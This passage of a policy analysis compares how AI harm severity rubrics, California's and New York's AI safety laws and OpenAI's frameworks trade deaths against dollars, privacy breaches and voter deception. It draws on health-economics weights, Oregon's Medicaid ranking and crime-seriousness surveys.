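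M would stay at level 2 even if the campaign had deceived 30 million people instead of 300,000, because the column for democratic norms has no number in it. Its levels are different kinds of event, from interference to voter suppression to the breakdown of institutions. A rater could move M up by arguing that deceiving so many voters undermines a democratic institution, but the rubric sets no threshold for how many is enough. The column for malicious content doesn't give M a higher level either, because "harmful misinformation affecting thousands" is level 2 there and level 3 is for harassment and incitement to violence.

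The privacy column has the opposite fault. Its levels depend mostly on how many people a breach affected, not on what it revealed. A leak of 900,000 names and email addresses would get the same level as P, and a leak of 800 people's psychiatric notes can't get above level 2.

Other verbal columns are hard to apply. For human and civil rights, level 2 is "significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands" and level 3 is "major to widespread rights violations affecting thousands". A rater has to decide whether a severe restriction is less bad than a major violation. For differential treatment, "systemic" discrimination is level 2, while "systemic oppression" is level 4, or level 5 if it is global.

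The writers could try to repair M's column by counting deceived voters, for example with the privacy column's cut-offs of up to 1,000 people for level 2 and up to a million for level 3. M would move to level 3, and the column would be more precise and easy to apply, at least when someone could estimate the number. But it would be no better matched to the other columns, because the writers would be assuming that deceiving one voter is as bad as exposing one person's data. Deceiving a voter might be worse, since a deceived electorate can choose a government for everyone, or less bad, since many of the deceived would have voted the same way anyway.

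### Exchange rates implied by the rubric

An implied exchange rate is the amount of one harm that a scale treats as equal to a given amount of another by putting both at the same level. The two ways to calculate it give very different answers.

One way to check how the levels match across kinds of harm is to compare any two harms that share a level. Level 3 includes both 99 deaths and a loss of $1 million, or about $10,000 a death. It also includes both one death and a loss of nearly $100 million. Level 4 includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 million, or $100 a death. These figures are shocking but not very informative, because they mostly reflect how wide the levels are. People can use wide levels without thinking that everything within one is equally bad.

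The better way is to compare the points where each harm crosses from one level to the next. If one death and a loss of 1 million dollars are each just enough for level 3, the scale treats them as equally severe. The same comparison works for privacy.

| Boundary | Deaths | Money | People exposed | Dollars per death | Dollars per person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
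| Start of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | 1 million | $1 million | $100 |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | No number | $10,000 | None |
| Start of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | No number | $100,000 | None |

A boundary between levels, unlike the width of a level, ranks some harms as worse than others. An attack that kills 99 people is level 3, and a fraud that costs 150 million dollars is level 4. If the levels rank badness across kinds of harm, their order alone implies that the fraud is worse than the attack.

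The rate of 1 million dollars a death is low by the standards of public policy. US agencies value a "statistical life", a measure based on what people give up for small reductions in risk, at more than ten times as much. At the top of level 4, the rate falls to 10,000 dollars a death, because the range for deaths widens from a hundredfold at level 3 to ten thousandfold at level 4, while the financial range stays at a hundredfold.

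The rate probably falls because the writers chose round numbers for each column separately. The argument that it should fall has some force. A loss of 10 billion dollars might do much more damage per dollar than a loss of 1 million, because banks fail and people who had no part in the original loss lose their jobs. The rubric's wording for this column also rises from "direct financial loss" at the lower levels to "economic collapse" at level 5. But if every death counts the same, each dollar in the 10 billion dollar loss would have to do a hundred times as much harm as each dollar in a loss of 100 million.

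The rate for privacy also falls, from 1,000 dollars a person to 100. That may be easier to justify, because a criminal who steals a million records may never use most of them. But it helps little in ranking P against F. P is as bad as a loss of 90 million dollars at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it is as bad as a loss of 900 million and would belong at level 4.

The financial column also has a gap between level 4, which ends at 10 billion dollars, and level 5, which starts at 100 billion. The property column has the same gap, and Saeri and colleagues repeat the figures in their paper, so this isn't just an error on one web page. An expert who expected a loss of 40 billion dollars had to choose a level even though neither range included it.

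Filling the gap between 10 billion and 100 billion dollars means choosing how many dollars of damage to treat as equal to one death. If level 4 ran up to 100 billion dollars, the rate at its boundary with level 5 would be 100,000 dollars a death, and if level 5 started at 10 billion, the rate would be 10,000.

### Casualties and dollars in laws and company frameworks

Several laws and company documents pair a number of casualties with a sum of money. The best known is California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death or serious injury.

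The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. None of the four incidents comes near the threshold. Two people died in V, and F's loss is 6 per cent of a billion dollars. The kinds of harm in P and M have no threshold of their own, so no number of exposed records or deceived voters is enough unless people are hurt or property is lost.

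California's SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, but the MIT rubric puts severe injuries without deaths at level 2, along with a loss of $10,000. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that severely burns 60 people and kills nobody. The accident would meet SB 53's casualty threshold but would only be level 2 in the rubric. The rubric's wording for higher levels is unclear because "casualties" usually includes the injured, but the level 2 anchor implies that level 3 begins with a death.

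Summaries of these definitions tend to leave out injuries. The opening summary of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The full definition a page later includes serious injuries. Anyone who relied on the summary would think that the accident with 60 burns didn't count.

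While the bill was in the legislature, legislators halved the number of casualties and left the billion dollars unchanged, which doubled the rate per person. The earlier version, described in another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, paired the billion dollars with the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or 10 million dollars a person.

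New York did the same. The original RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models, set a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, according to BillTrack50's summary. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the first figure to more than 50 people and keeps the second. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* page, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the amendments brought New York's law closer to California's, the matching figures are not two independent judgments that 50 people and a billion dollars belong at the same level.

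Both laws exclude falls in the value of shares. If an AI system caused a market crash that cut the value of shares by 50 billion dollars, that loss would not count towards the billion. The rate of 20 million dollars a person therefore applies only to some kinds of financial harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If we read these as 2,000 people and 200 billion dollars, the rate is 100 million dollars a person. The wording is loose, so the rate could also be about 22 million (9,000 people and 200 billion dollars) or 450 million (2,000 people and 900 billion dollars).

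The framework also has a criterion close to the UN's third attribute. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if, among other conditions, its severe harms would be immediate or infeasible to remedy. A capability whose severe harms build up slowly and can feasibly be remedied doesn't qualify, however large those harms are.

OpenAI's other definition is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The risks covered include more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses from a single incident. The document doesn't mention injuries, although OpenAI also promises in it to cover catastrophic risks as California defines them. OpenAI cautions that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The company therefore uses a rate of 20 million dollars a death for legal compliance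 and something like 100 million dollars a casualty for its own policy.

The second figure may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September the company was still applying the framework to its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

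Researchers use such pairs too. In a footnote, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines catastrophic risks as ones that can result in 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars in economic costs, which works out to 10 million dollars per death. It calls this "a somewhat arbitrary threshold".

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person | Do serious injuries count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
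| California and New York, earlier versions | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes, like deaths |
| California and New York, final versions | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | Yes, like deaths |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | Yes, if grave |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | Not mentioned |

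The rows are not perfectly comparable, because "economic damage" can include lost output and wages, while California counts only damage to or loss of property. This explains some of the difference between the rates, but it can hardly explain all of the gap between 100 million dollars a person and the MIT rubric's 10,000 dollars a death.

The choice of rate can reverse the order of V and F. At 30 million dollars a death, F's 60 million dollars is as bad as V's two deaths. F is as bad as 60 deaths at the MIT rubric's rate of 1 million and three deaths at California's 20 million, so it is worse than V at both rates. At 100 million, F is less bad than one death, so V is worse.

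### Prices or separate triggers

The people who write these thresholds could fairly reply that 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage may each be enough to justify a state's attention without being equally bad. Similarly, a house's smoke and carbon monoxide alarms are each set to go off when someone ought to act, but comparing their settings doesn't show how bad smoke is relative to carbon monoxide.

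The history of the laws supports this reply. Legislators in California and New York probably lowered the casualty figure because they thought 100 casualties was too many to wait for. If the pairs equated casualties with money, the change would mean legislators had decided that a casualty was twice as bad, relative to money, as they had previously thought, which is much harder to believe. OpenAI similarly says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it also has safeguards against lesser harms.

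To test the reply, suppose one incident kills 45 people and damages no property, while another destroys property worth $1.1 billion and hurts nobody. Both involve the conduct that SB 53 requires for a catastrophe, but only the second is catastrophic under the law.

A defender of SB 53 could say that the loss of property really is worse, but that would put a price on deaths after all, of more than 24 million dollars each. They could also say that the state has another reason to single out the loss, such as that the police will investigate 45 deaths anyway, or that any simple rule gives a few odd results. The last two answers are reasonable grounds for a law that decides when companies must plan and report, but neither implies that the threshold separates worse incidents from less bad ones. A court or journalist who cited the law as evidence that a loss of 1.1 billion dollars is worse than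 45 deaths would be misreading it.

The same defence is harder to make for a severity scale, because its levels are meant to record how bad things are. Mylius still makes a version of it, writing, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". On this view, the rubric is ten separate scales, so level 3 for deaths can't be compared with level 4 for money, and the exchange rates above are meaningless.

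That answer is incomplete because some uses of the rubric compare levels across categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, has a preset search for malicious incidents that caused severe or catastrophic harm, "most severe first". It selects incidents whose highest score in any category is at least 4 and sorts them by that score. With the anchors in the table above, the list would include a fraud that cost 150 million dollars but not an attack that killed 99 people, unless the attack reached level 4 in another category. Experts in the survey were also supposed to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, which is possible only if the levels in different columns are comparable.

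Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the anchors at each level "might not be equivalent", and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to more than 1 million. They say they needed some rubric to get estimates across so many kinds of harm and used the best one they could find. They add that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the threshold they use to compare risks in their results, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

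Their example is only a small problem by itself, since level 5 has no upper limit and both harms belong there. The mismatch matters more at level 4, which groups an authoritarian takeover with 100 deaths or a loss of 100 million dollars. If permanent authoritarian rule is as bad as 100 million deaths, it is hard to see how a takeover that might last for decades could be only as bad as 100 deaths.

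The survey asked about the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten columns covered harm to them. The researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgment about the risk. The researchers left this risk out of their main chart.

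### Starting from the exchange rate

A committee could avoid setting the rate between deaths and dollars by accident if it chose the rate first and calculated the anchors from it. For example, it could keep the MIT rubric's boundaries for deaths, adopt California's 20 million dollars a person as the rate for a death, and calculate the dollar boundaries from those.

| Boundary | Deaths | Matching loss at $20 million a death | Loss in the MIT rubric |
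|---|---|---|---|
| Start of level 3 | 1 | $20 million | $1 million |
| Start of level 4 | 100 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Start of level 5 | 1 million | $20 trillion | $100 billion |

V and F both stay at level 3, and the 150-million-dollar fraud no longer ranks above 99 deaths. But a financial loss has to reach 20 trillion dollars, more than half of annual US economic output, to count as catastrophic. Many people would call a loss of 1 trillion dollars a catastrophe, and it would rate only as severe on this scale.

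The committee could instead keep the rubric's money figures and calculate the death thresholds from them. Level 4 would then begin at 5 deaths. Level 5 would begin at 5,000 deaths, or at 500 if the committee closed the gap by starting level 5 at 10 billion dollars. A bus crash could then be rated severe, and a large earthquake would be at the same level as human extinction.

If the committee dislikes both results, it can let the rate change with the size of the harm, as the MIT rubric does. It would then have to explain why a death matters less, relative to money, when many people die. It would still need rates for an exposed record and a deceived voter to place P and M, and neither California's law nor OpenAI's definitions include those rates.

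## Measuring trade-offs between harms: methods from health economics

A committee that sets its exchange rates before writing the anchors needs a source for those rates. Health economists have worked for about half a century on a smaller version of this problem, how to put blindness, pain and death on one measure. They mostly ask people what they would give up to avoid each condition, then turn the answers into numbers. However, different questions give different numbers for the same condition.

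### QALYs and DALYs

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures the health people have. A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year in poorer health usually counts as a fraction of one, and death counts as zero.

QALYs = years in each state of health × quality weight of that state, added up over all the states

*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 report for the US Congress, gives the example of a group of people who die at 71.6 on average. They spend 65.2 years in good health, 4.5 years with a disability that doesn't keep them in bed (weight 0.59) and 1.9 years in bed (weight 0.34). That makes 65.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 68.5 QALYs each, so they lose the equivalent of 3.1 healthy years to disability.

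The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures the health people lose, so a higher number is worse. It uses a disability weight that ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for death.

DALYs = years of life lost + (people affected × years affected × disability weight)

Suppose a hospital's AI dosing software recommends too much of an antibiotic. One patient dies 30 years early, and ten others live for 30 years with severe hearing loss and ringing in the ears. *Hearing Loss Prevalence, Years Lived With Disability, and Hearing Aid Use* gives that condition a weight of 0.267.

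- Death: 1 × 30 = 30
- Hearing loss: 10 × 30 × 0.267 = 80.1
- Total: 110.1 DALYs

On these figures, the hearing loss accounts for most of the harm, and four such cases would outweigh the death. The figures imply an exchange rate between the two harms, but anyone can look it up and dispute it. Calculating the sum also requires assuming that harms to different people add up, which is a separate question.

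### Asking people for the numbers

The weights come from surveys. The examples below apply each method to deafness in someone with 40 years left to live, using invented answers.

| Method | Question | Answer and resulting weight | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What risk of immediate death would you accept for a treatment that otherwise restores full health? | 5 per cent, so 0.05 | Many people shrink from any gamble with death, which makes the condition look mild |
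| Time trade-off | How many years in full health would be as good as 40 years deaf? | 34, so 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15 | People who care less about distant years give them up too easily; others refuse to give up any |
| Person trade-off | How many cures would be as good as saving 1,000 people from death? | 5,000, so 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2 | Views about fairness affect the answers, and small changes of wording can move them a lot |
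| Paired comparison | Which of these two people is healthier? | No weight from a single answer | The answers give no distance from death |

Only the person trade-off has respondents judge harm to other people, as a regulator must. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* describes the method as rarely used and "offensive to some".

Researchers can also ask people to rate each condition from 0 to 100, which is cheap and easy to understand. But respondents don't have to give anything up, and they tend to spread their answers along the scale, so minor problems can look serious. On a scale based on ratings by residents of San Diego, wearing glasses or contact lenses reduces the quality of a year by 0.101. Ten people wearing glasses for a year would then lose slightly more health than one person who was dead for that year. In the hearing study's more recent weights, poor near vision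 has a weight of 0.011.

*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) found that researchers differed in whom they asked, how they described the conditions, and which method they chose.

### How the Global Burden of Disease studies got their weights

The most widely used weights come from the Global Burden of Disease studies, which estimate how much health people lose to each disease and injury worldwide. For the 1996 study, ten health experts evaluated 483 states of health, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected to letting such a small group set weights for the world, and the later studies asked the public.

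Joshua Salomon and colleagues published the first public weights in 2012. They surveyed about 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,000 online. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* explains that respondents read pairs of descriptions, each of 35 words or fewer and with no clinical language, and chose the healthier person.

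The number comes from how often people agree. If 95 per cent of respondents say that A is healthier than B, the two conditions are probably further apart than if 55 per cent do. A statistical model uses these percentages to place every condition on a line, but the line has no fixed ends. To fix them, the researchers asked some people to compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents cases of a disease. This comparison is a person trade-off, a method that offends some respondents, and it still determines how far each condition is from death.

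*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its data brought the total to more than 60,000 respondents, but the question meant to fix the ends of the scale proved unworkable.

People in different countries mostly rank the conditions similarly. In the 2012 study, each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results (1 would be perfect agreement), except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But a high correlation can hide large differences in the weights. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people. Their results correlated highly with the Global Burden of Disease weights, yet 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two.

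Some weights are also very uncertain within a single country. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* gives a stay in intensive care a weight of 0.741, with an uncertainty range of 0.498 to 0.924.

A few weights changed sharply between studies. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 with the expert panel to about 0.2 with the public. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 in the 2012 study to 0.215 in the next revision, after the researchers rewrote the description of the condition to mention trouble communicating and effects on mood. The 2012 weight for severe hearing loss with ringing was below 0.1, so in the hospital example the ten deafened patients together would have counted for less than the one death.

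An anchor that briefly describes a privacy breach could mention the fear of blackmail or leave it out, and that choice might matter more than the researchers' elicitation method.

### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to use such weights to set policy. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and spent the money on care for pregnant women and children instead. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was trying to raise 100,000 dollars for a transplant. In 1989 the state decided to cover everyone below the poverty line but to limit which treatments it would pay for, so an eleven-member commission had to rank them.

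Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, sent the legislature copies of the main federal documents about what followed. The commission's first list, in May 1990, ranked each pairing of a condition with a treatment by this formula, with the lowest result at the top:

cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Doctors estimated how patients would be in five years with and without the treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents rated symptoms and limitations from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100, and these ratings were used as weights. One kind of ear surgery cost 1,500 dollars and had a net benefit of 0.241 over 69 years. Its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was therefore 1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69), or about 90 dollars.

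The list caused an outcry. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), which was hostile to the whole plan, reported that treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis. Care for people with AIDS was at the bottom, and childhood immunisations were missing. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the list for the state, explain in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the thumb-sucking treatment was for misaligned teeth. They write that the results conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, physician or not.

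Suppose a 150-dollar treatment raises quality of life by 0.05 for 10 years, and a 50,000-dollar treatment raises it by 0.5 for 40 years. The first costs 300 dollars per QALY and the second 2,500, so the first ranks higher on cost-effectiveness, although it does a fortieth as much good for each patient. DiPrete and Coffman conclude that such an analysis can't show how important it is to treat the condition in the first place.

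That conclusion seems too strong. The net benefit does include how bad the condition is, but dividing by cost can affect the ranking more. A severity scale doesn't divide by the cost of a remedy, so it wouldn't repeat this mistake. Oregon's data also seem to have been poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with published studies of cost-effectiveness and found a correlation of −0.08, so the list failed even to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, which was the formula's purpose.

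Better data would probably not have satisfied everyone. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the urge to save people in immediate danger whatever the cost. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* describes Oregon as confirming the rule, because the commission had to move potentially life-saving treatments above more efficient ones.

The commission abandoned the formula and instead ranked 17 broad categories of treatment, starting with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery. It then put each treatment in a category, ordered the treatments within each category by net benefit, and moved items by hand where the result looked wrong. The 1991 list had 709 lines, with bacterial pneumonia first and life support for babies born without most of the brain last. The state planned to pay for the first 587.

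In August 1992, the federal government refused to approve the plan, writing that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life was worth less than a nondisabled person's. Its main evidence was the telephone survey, although the survey now had a smaller role. Oregon had calculated that replacing every survey weight with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, including one that would move 161.

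The commission reluctantly removed the survey data, and federal lawyers barred most other measures of health outcomes. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commissioners then relied more on their own judgment, and much of what the public had said influenced the list that way. Oregon introduced a new scoring method in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that the commission adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of items by hand under this method, compared with more than 70 per cent under the previous one.

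### The value of a statistical life

Governments also put a monetary value on preventing deaths. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 14.2 million dollars, and on average one fewer of them would die. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) gives a value of 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise.

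The "value of a statistical life" is a misleading name for a figure that describes how people trade money against small risks of death when nobody knows who will die. It is not what a person would accept in return for certain death, since most people would refuse any sum, or what a killer owes the victim's family.

Even for that purpose, officials have to make value judgments. Richer people will pay more to reduce a risk, but US agencies generally don't assign higher values to their lives. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value it assigned to children's lives, then withdrew the change in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

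At 14.2 million dollars a death, the two killings (V) come to 28.4 million, less than half the amount of the fraud (F). But V's victims did not face a small risk that they could have paid to reduce. Ranking V below F by this figure means assuming that what people pay to avoid a tiny chance of death also measures how bad it is to kill them.

### Objections from fairness and from bad preferences

Disability advocates object to QALYs in general as well as to Oregon's survey. Suppose two people would each live 40 more years if saved, one is blind, and a year of blindness has a quality weight of 0.8. Saving the blind person produces 32 QALYs and saving the other produces 40. A hospital that maximised QALYs would save the sighted person.

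Giving blindness the same weight as full health would remove the unfairness, but blinding someone would then count as no harm. DALYs avoid part of the dilemma. The Global Burden of Disease studies count both deaths as 40 lost years of life, because the calculation of years lost ignores what health the person would have had. A severity scale can likewise grade an injury by its disability weight without treating the death of someone who already has that disability as less severe.

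Deciding who should set the weights is harder. People who have a disability often rate it as less bad than people without it do, and Oregon's commissioners saw this in their own data. People without the disability may not know what living with it is like, or some disabled people may have lowered their expectations and now underrate what they lost. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, so choosing whom to ask is partly a value judgment.

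Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord raised another problem in 1999, when they criticised the person trade-offs behind the expert panel's weights. The panel considered two questions about each condition:

- How many people with the condition would have to live a year longer for this to be as good as 1,000 healthy people living a year longer?
- How many people would a treatment have to cure for this to be as good as 1,000 healthy people living a year longer?

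If blindness has a weight of 0.6, the answer to the first question should be 2,500 and the answer to the second about 1,667. But someone who thinks a blind person's life is as worth extending as anyone else's will answer 1,000 to the first, which implies a weight of zero, and may still answer 1,667 to the second. The panel's procedure required members to revise their answers until both implied the same weight.

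Arnesen and Nord were right to object, because the two answers don't contradict each other. The first is about whom it is fair to save, and the second is about how bad blindness is. A severity scale needs only the second question, and the later Global Burden of Disease surveys dropped the first.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts that preferences measure how bad a health condition is. A preference shows what someone would choose, and that choice may depend on false beliefs about the condition or on a few seconds' thought. In *Valuing Health* (2015), he argues for judging health states by how much they limit people's activities and how much suffering they cause, rather than by averaging survey answers.

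The hearing loss example supports him. Its weight rose more than sixfold once the description mentioned that deaf people may have trouble communicating with hearing people, which anyone could have worked out. This suggests that many respondents had no settled view for the survey to measure. The usual reply is that assessors make mistakes too, and that researchers can at least repeat a survey and publish the spread of answers. This is a good reason to give assessors survey results, but not to let an average overrule their judgment.

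### Extra weight for severe conditions

Many people think that the same improvement in health matters more for someone who is very ill. NICE, the body that decides which medicines England's health service should fund, gives QALYs a weight of 1, 1.2 or 1.7 depending on the severity of the patients' condition. Wailoo (2024) explains in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* that severity depends on how many future QALYs the patients lose under current care compared with other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number lost, and the proportional shortfall is the share lost.

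A weight of 1.2 requires an absolute shortfall of at least 12 QALYs or a proportional shortfall of at least 85 per cent. A weight of 1.7 requires at least 18 QALYs or 95 per cent. An old patient who expects 1 QALY instead of 10 has lost 90 per cent and gets 1.2. A young patient who expects 20 QALYs instead of 40 has lost half but gets 1.7, because the absolute shortfall is 20 QALYs.

The public seems to set different thresholds for severity. In the Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, people described a condition as severe once its proportional shortfall reached about 50 per cent, and as very severe from about 65 per cent. The weight they gave to treating severe conditions levelled off at about 1.7, which is NICE's top weight.

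The weights affect how much the health service will pay. NICE's usual limit for medicines is 25,000 to 35,000 pounds per QALY, a range it raised in 2026. At the top of the range, a weight of 1.7 raises the limit to 59,500 pounds. That year, NICE also consulted on new values for states of health and commissioned a study of how they would change the number of decisions that qualify for extra weight.

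A severity scale for harms shouldn't copy these multipliers without a good reason. NICE uses them to decide whom to help, after it has measured how much health a treatment would add. If a scale graded an injury by the QALYs lost and then multiplied the result by 1.7 because the loss was large, it would count the same loss twice.

### From health to fraud, privacy and manipulation

Economists already apply QALYs to some harms that involve no physical injury. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, a report for the UK's Home Office, estimate the emotional harm to fraud victims in England and Wales with this formula:

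likelihood of the harm × reduction in quality of life × duration in years × £70,000

If a year in full health is valued at 70,000 pounds, and 30 per cent of victims had anxiety that reduced their quality of life by a tenth for three months, the average harm per victim would be 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 70,000 = 525 pounds (these inputs are invented). Cornwell and Watkins, who could include only fear, depression and anxiety, put the emotional harm from fraud against individuals at 1.9 billion pounds and the financial loss at 3.2 billion.

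Which?, a UK consumer group, used victims' ratings of their own lives instead. Scam victims rated their life satisfaction 0.17 points lower than other people did on a scale from 0 to 10, and Which? valued this difference at £2,509 per victim. Those who lost money lost about £600 on average. The emotional harm is about four times the financial loss by this method, but about three-fifths of it in the Home Office's figures. Different samples may explain some of the gap. Life satisfaction also reflects harms that the Home Office left out, and perhaps other differences between victims and everyone else.

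The Home Office also has a table of costs for different crimes. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a homicide at about 3.3 million pounds, a fraud at 2,000 and a cybercrime, which includes viruses and unauthorised access to personal data, at 750. Multiplying these costs by the number of victims gives about 6.7 million pounds for the killings (V), 80 million for the frauds (F) and 675 million for the breach of health records (P), which would make the breach a hundred times as bad as the killings.

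That result is not credible as a ranking. The 750 pounds is an average that includes defensive spending, and it covers both breaches like P and virus attacks. Haslam and colleagues intend their figures for appraising policies that reduce crime, and warn against treating them as precise costs of each crime.

A time trade-off would fit P better, because interviewers could ask people how much of their life they would give up to keep their health records from being exposed in this particular breach. Suppose V's victims lost 40 years each, or 80 years in total. Divided among P's 900,000 victims, that is about 47 minutes each. If harms add up across people, P is worse than V if its victims would give up more than 47 minutes on average. No interview could reliably measure an answer that small. For the 40,000 victims of F, the figure is about 17 and a half hours, which is at least large enough for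 people to consider.

Paired comparison could also carry over to AI harms. Researchers could describe two people, one whose psychiatric notes have leaked and one who has lost 1,500 dollars, and ask respondents which has been harmed more. With enough answers, they could place different kinds of harm on one line. The ends of the line would again be hard to fix. Full health and death are endpoints for every disease, but there is no state of full privacy that everyone would recognise, and the worst possible loss of privacy is not obviously as bad as death. To put the line on the same scale as deaths, researchers would have to ask how many leaks are as bad as one death, and some respondents would refuse to answer.

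Recent studies of AI and personal data measure parts of these trade-offs. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) measures how much people would pay for a privacy label and how betrayed they felt when an AI system put their data at risk. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) covers 14 harms from the use of personal data, including manipulation, but measures how far people agree that each could happen rather than how bad it would be. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) infers the relative importance of several ethical principles from people's repeated choices between AI systems. None of these studies uses a scale with death or full health as an endpoint.

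The trade-offs also seem to depend on the setting, which a single weight for "privacy" would hide. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) had people choose between privacy and other goals in automated decisions. For mortgages, 62 per cent chose privacy over a lower risk of manipulation, which the study treats as a security problem, compared with 55 per cent for insurance. The differences between settings were statistically significant for some other pairs of goals.

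Manipulation, as in the deceitful campaign (M), is the hardest case. State of Life, a consultancy, has advised the UK regulator Ofcom to consider wellbeing-adjusted life years for evaluating the country's Online Safety Act. This unit is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It doesn't rely on a state of full health and could cover the distress of someone who discovers a deception. But a voter who never discovers it may be as satisfied as before, and one who comes to support the manipulator's candidate may be more satisfied. Asking such voters what they would give up to avoid the deception doesn't help much either, because the campaign may have changed the preferences the question is supposed to measure. Researchers could ask people who were not targets, but they would be judging harm to the election as well as to the voters, and the harm to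 the election can't be measured as lost quality of life.

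## Surveying how people rank crimes and online harms

Criminologists have asked people to rank different kinds of harm since the 1960s. Their surveys put killings, frauds, bribes and obscene phone calls on one scale, so these surveys are probably the closest thing to direct evidence of how people would rank the four incidents.

### Comparing crimes with a stolen bicycle

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang started this research with *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They wanted a better measure than the FBI's crime index, which counted a murder and a car theft as one offence each. They took offences from the Philadelphia police code, described each in a sentence, and had students, police officers and juvenile court judges rate them.

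Their main method was magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had developed for sensations such as loudness. A rater compares each crime with a standard crime that has a fixed number. A crime that seems twice as serious gets twice that number, and there is no upper limit.

Wolfgang and other researchers later used the method in a 1977 survey of 60,000 American adults, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics published as *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985). Interviewers told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, then asked them to rate 25 other crimes. The lists varied from person to person and covered 204 items in total. The researchers averaged the answers and rescaled them so that stealing one dollar scored 1.

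| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A person stabs a victim to death | 35.7 |
| A legislator takes a $10,000 bribe to vote for a law | 16.9 |
| A doctor cheats a federal health insurance plan of $10,000 | 13.5 |
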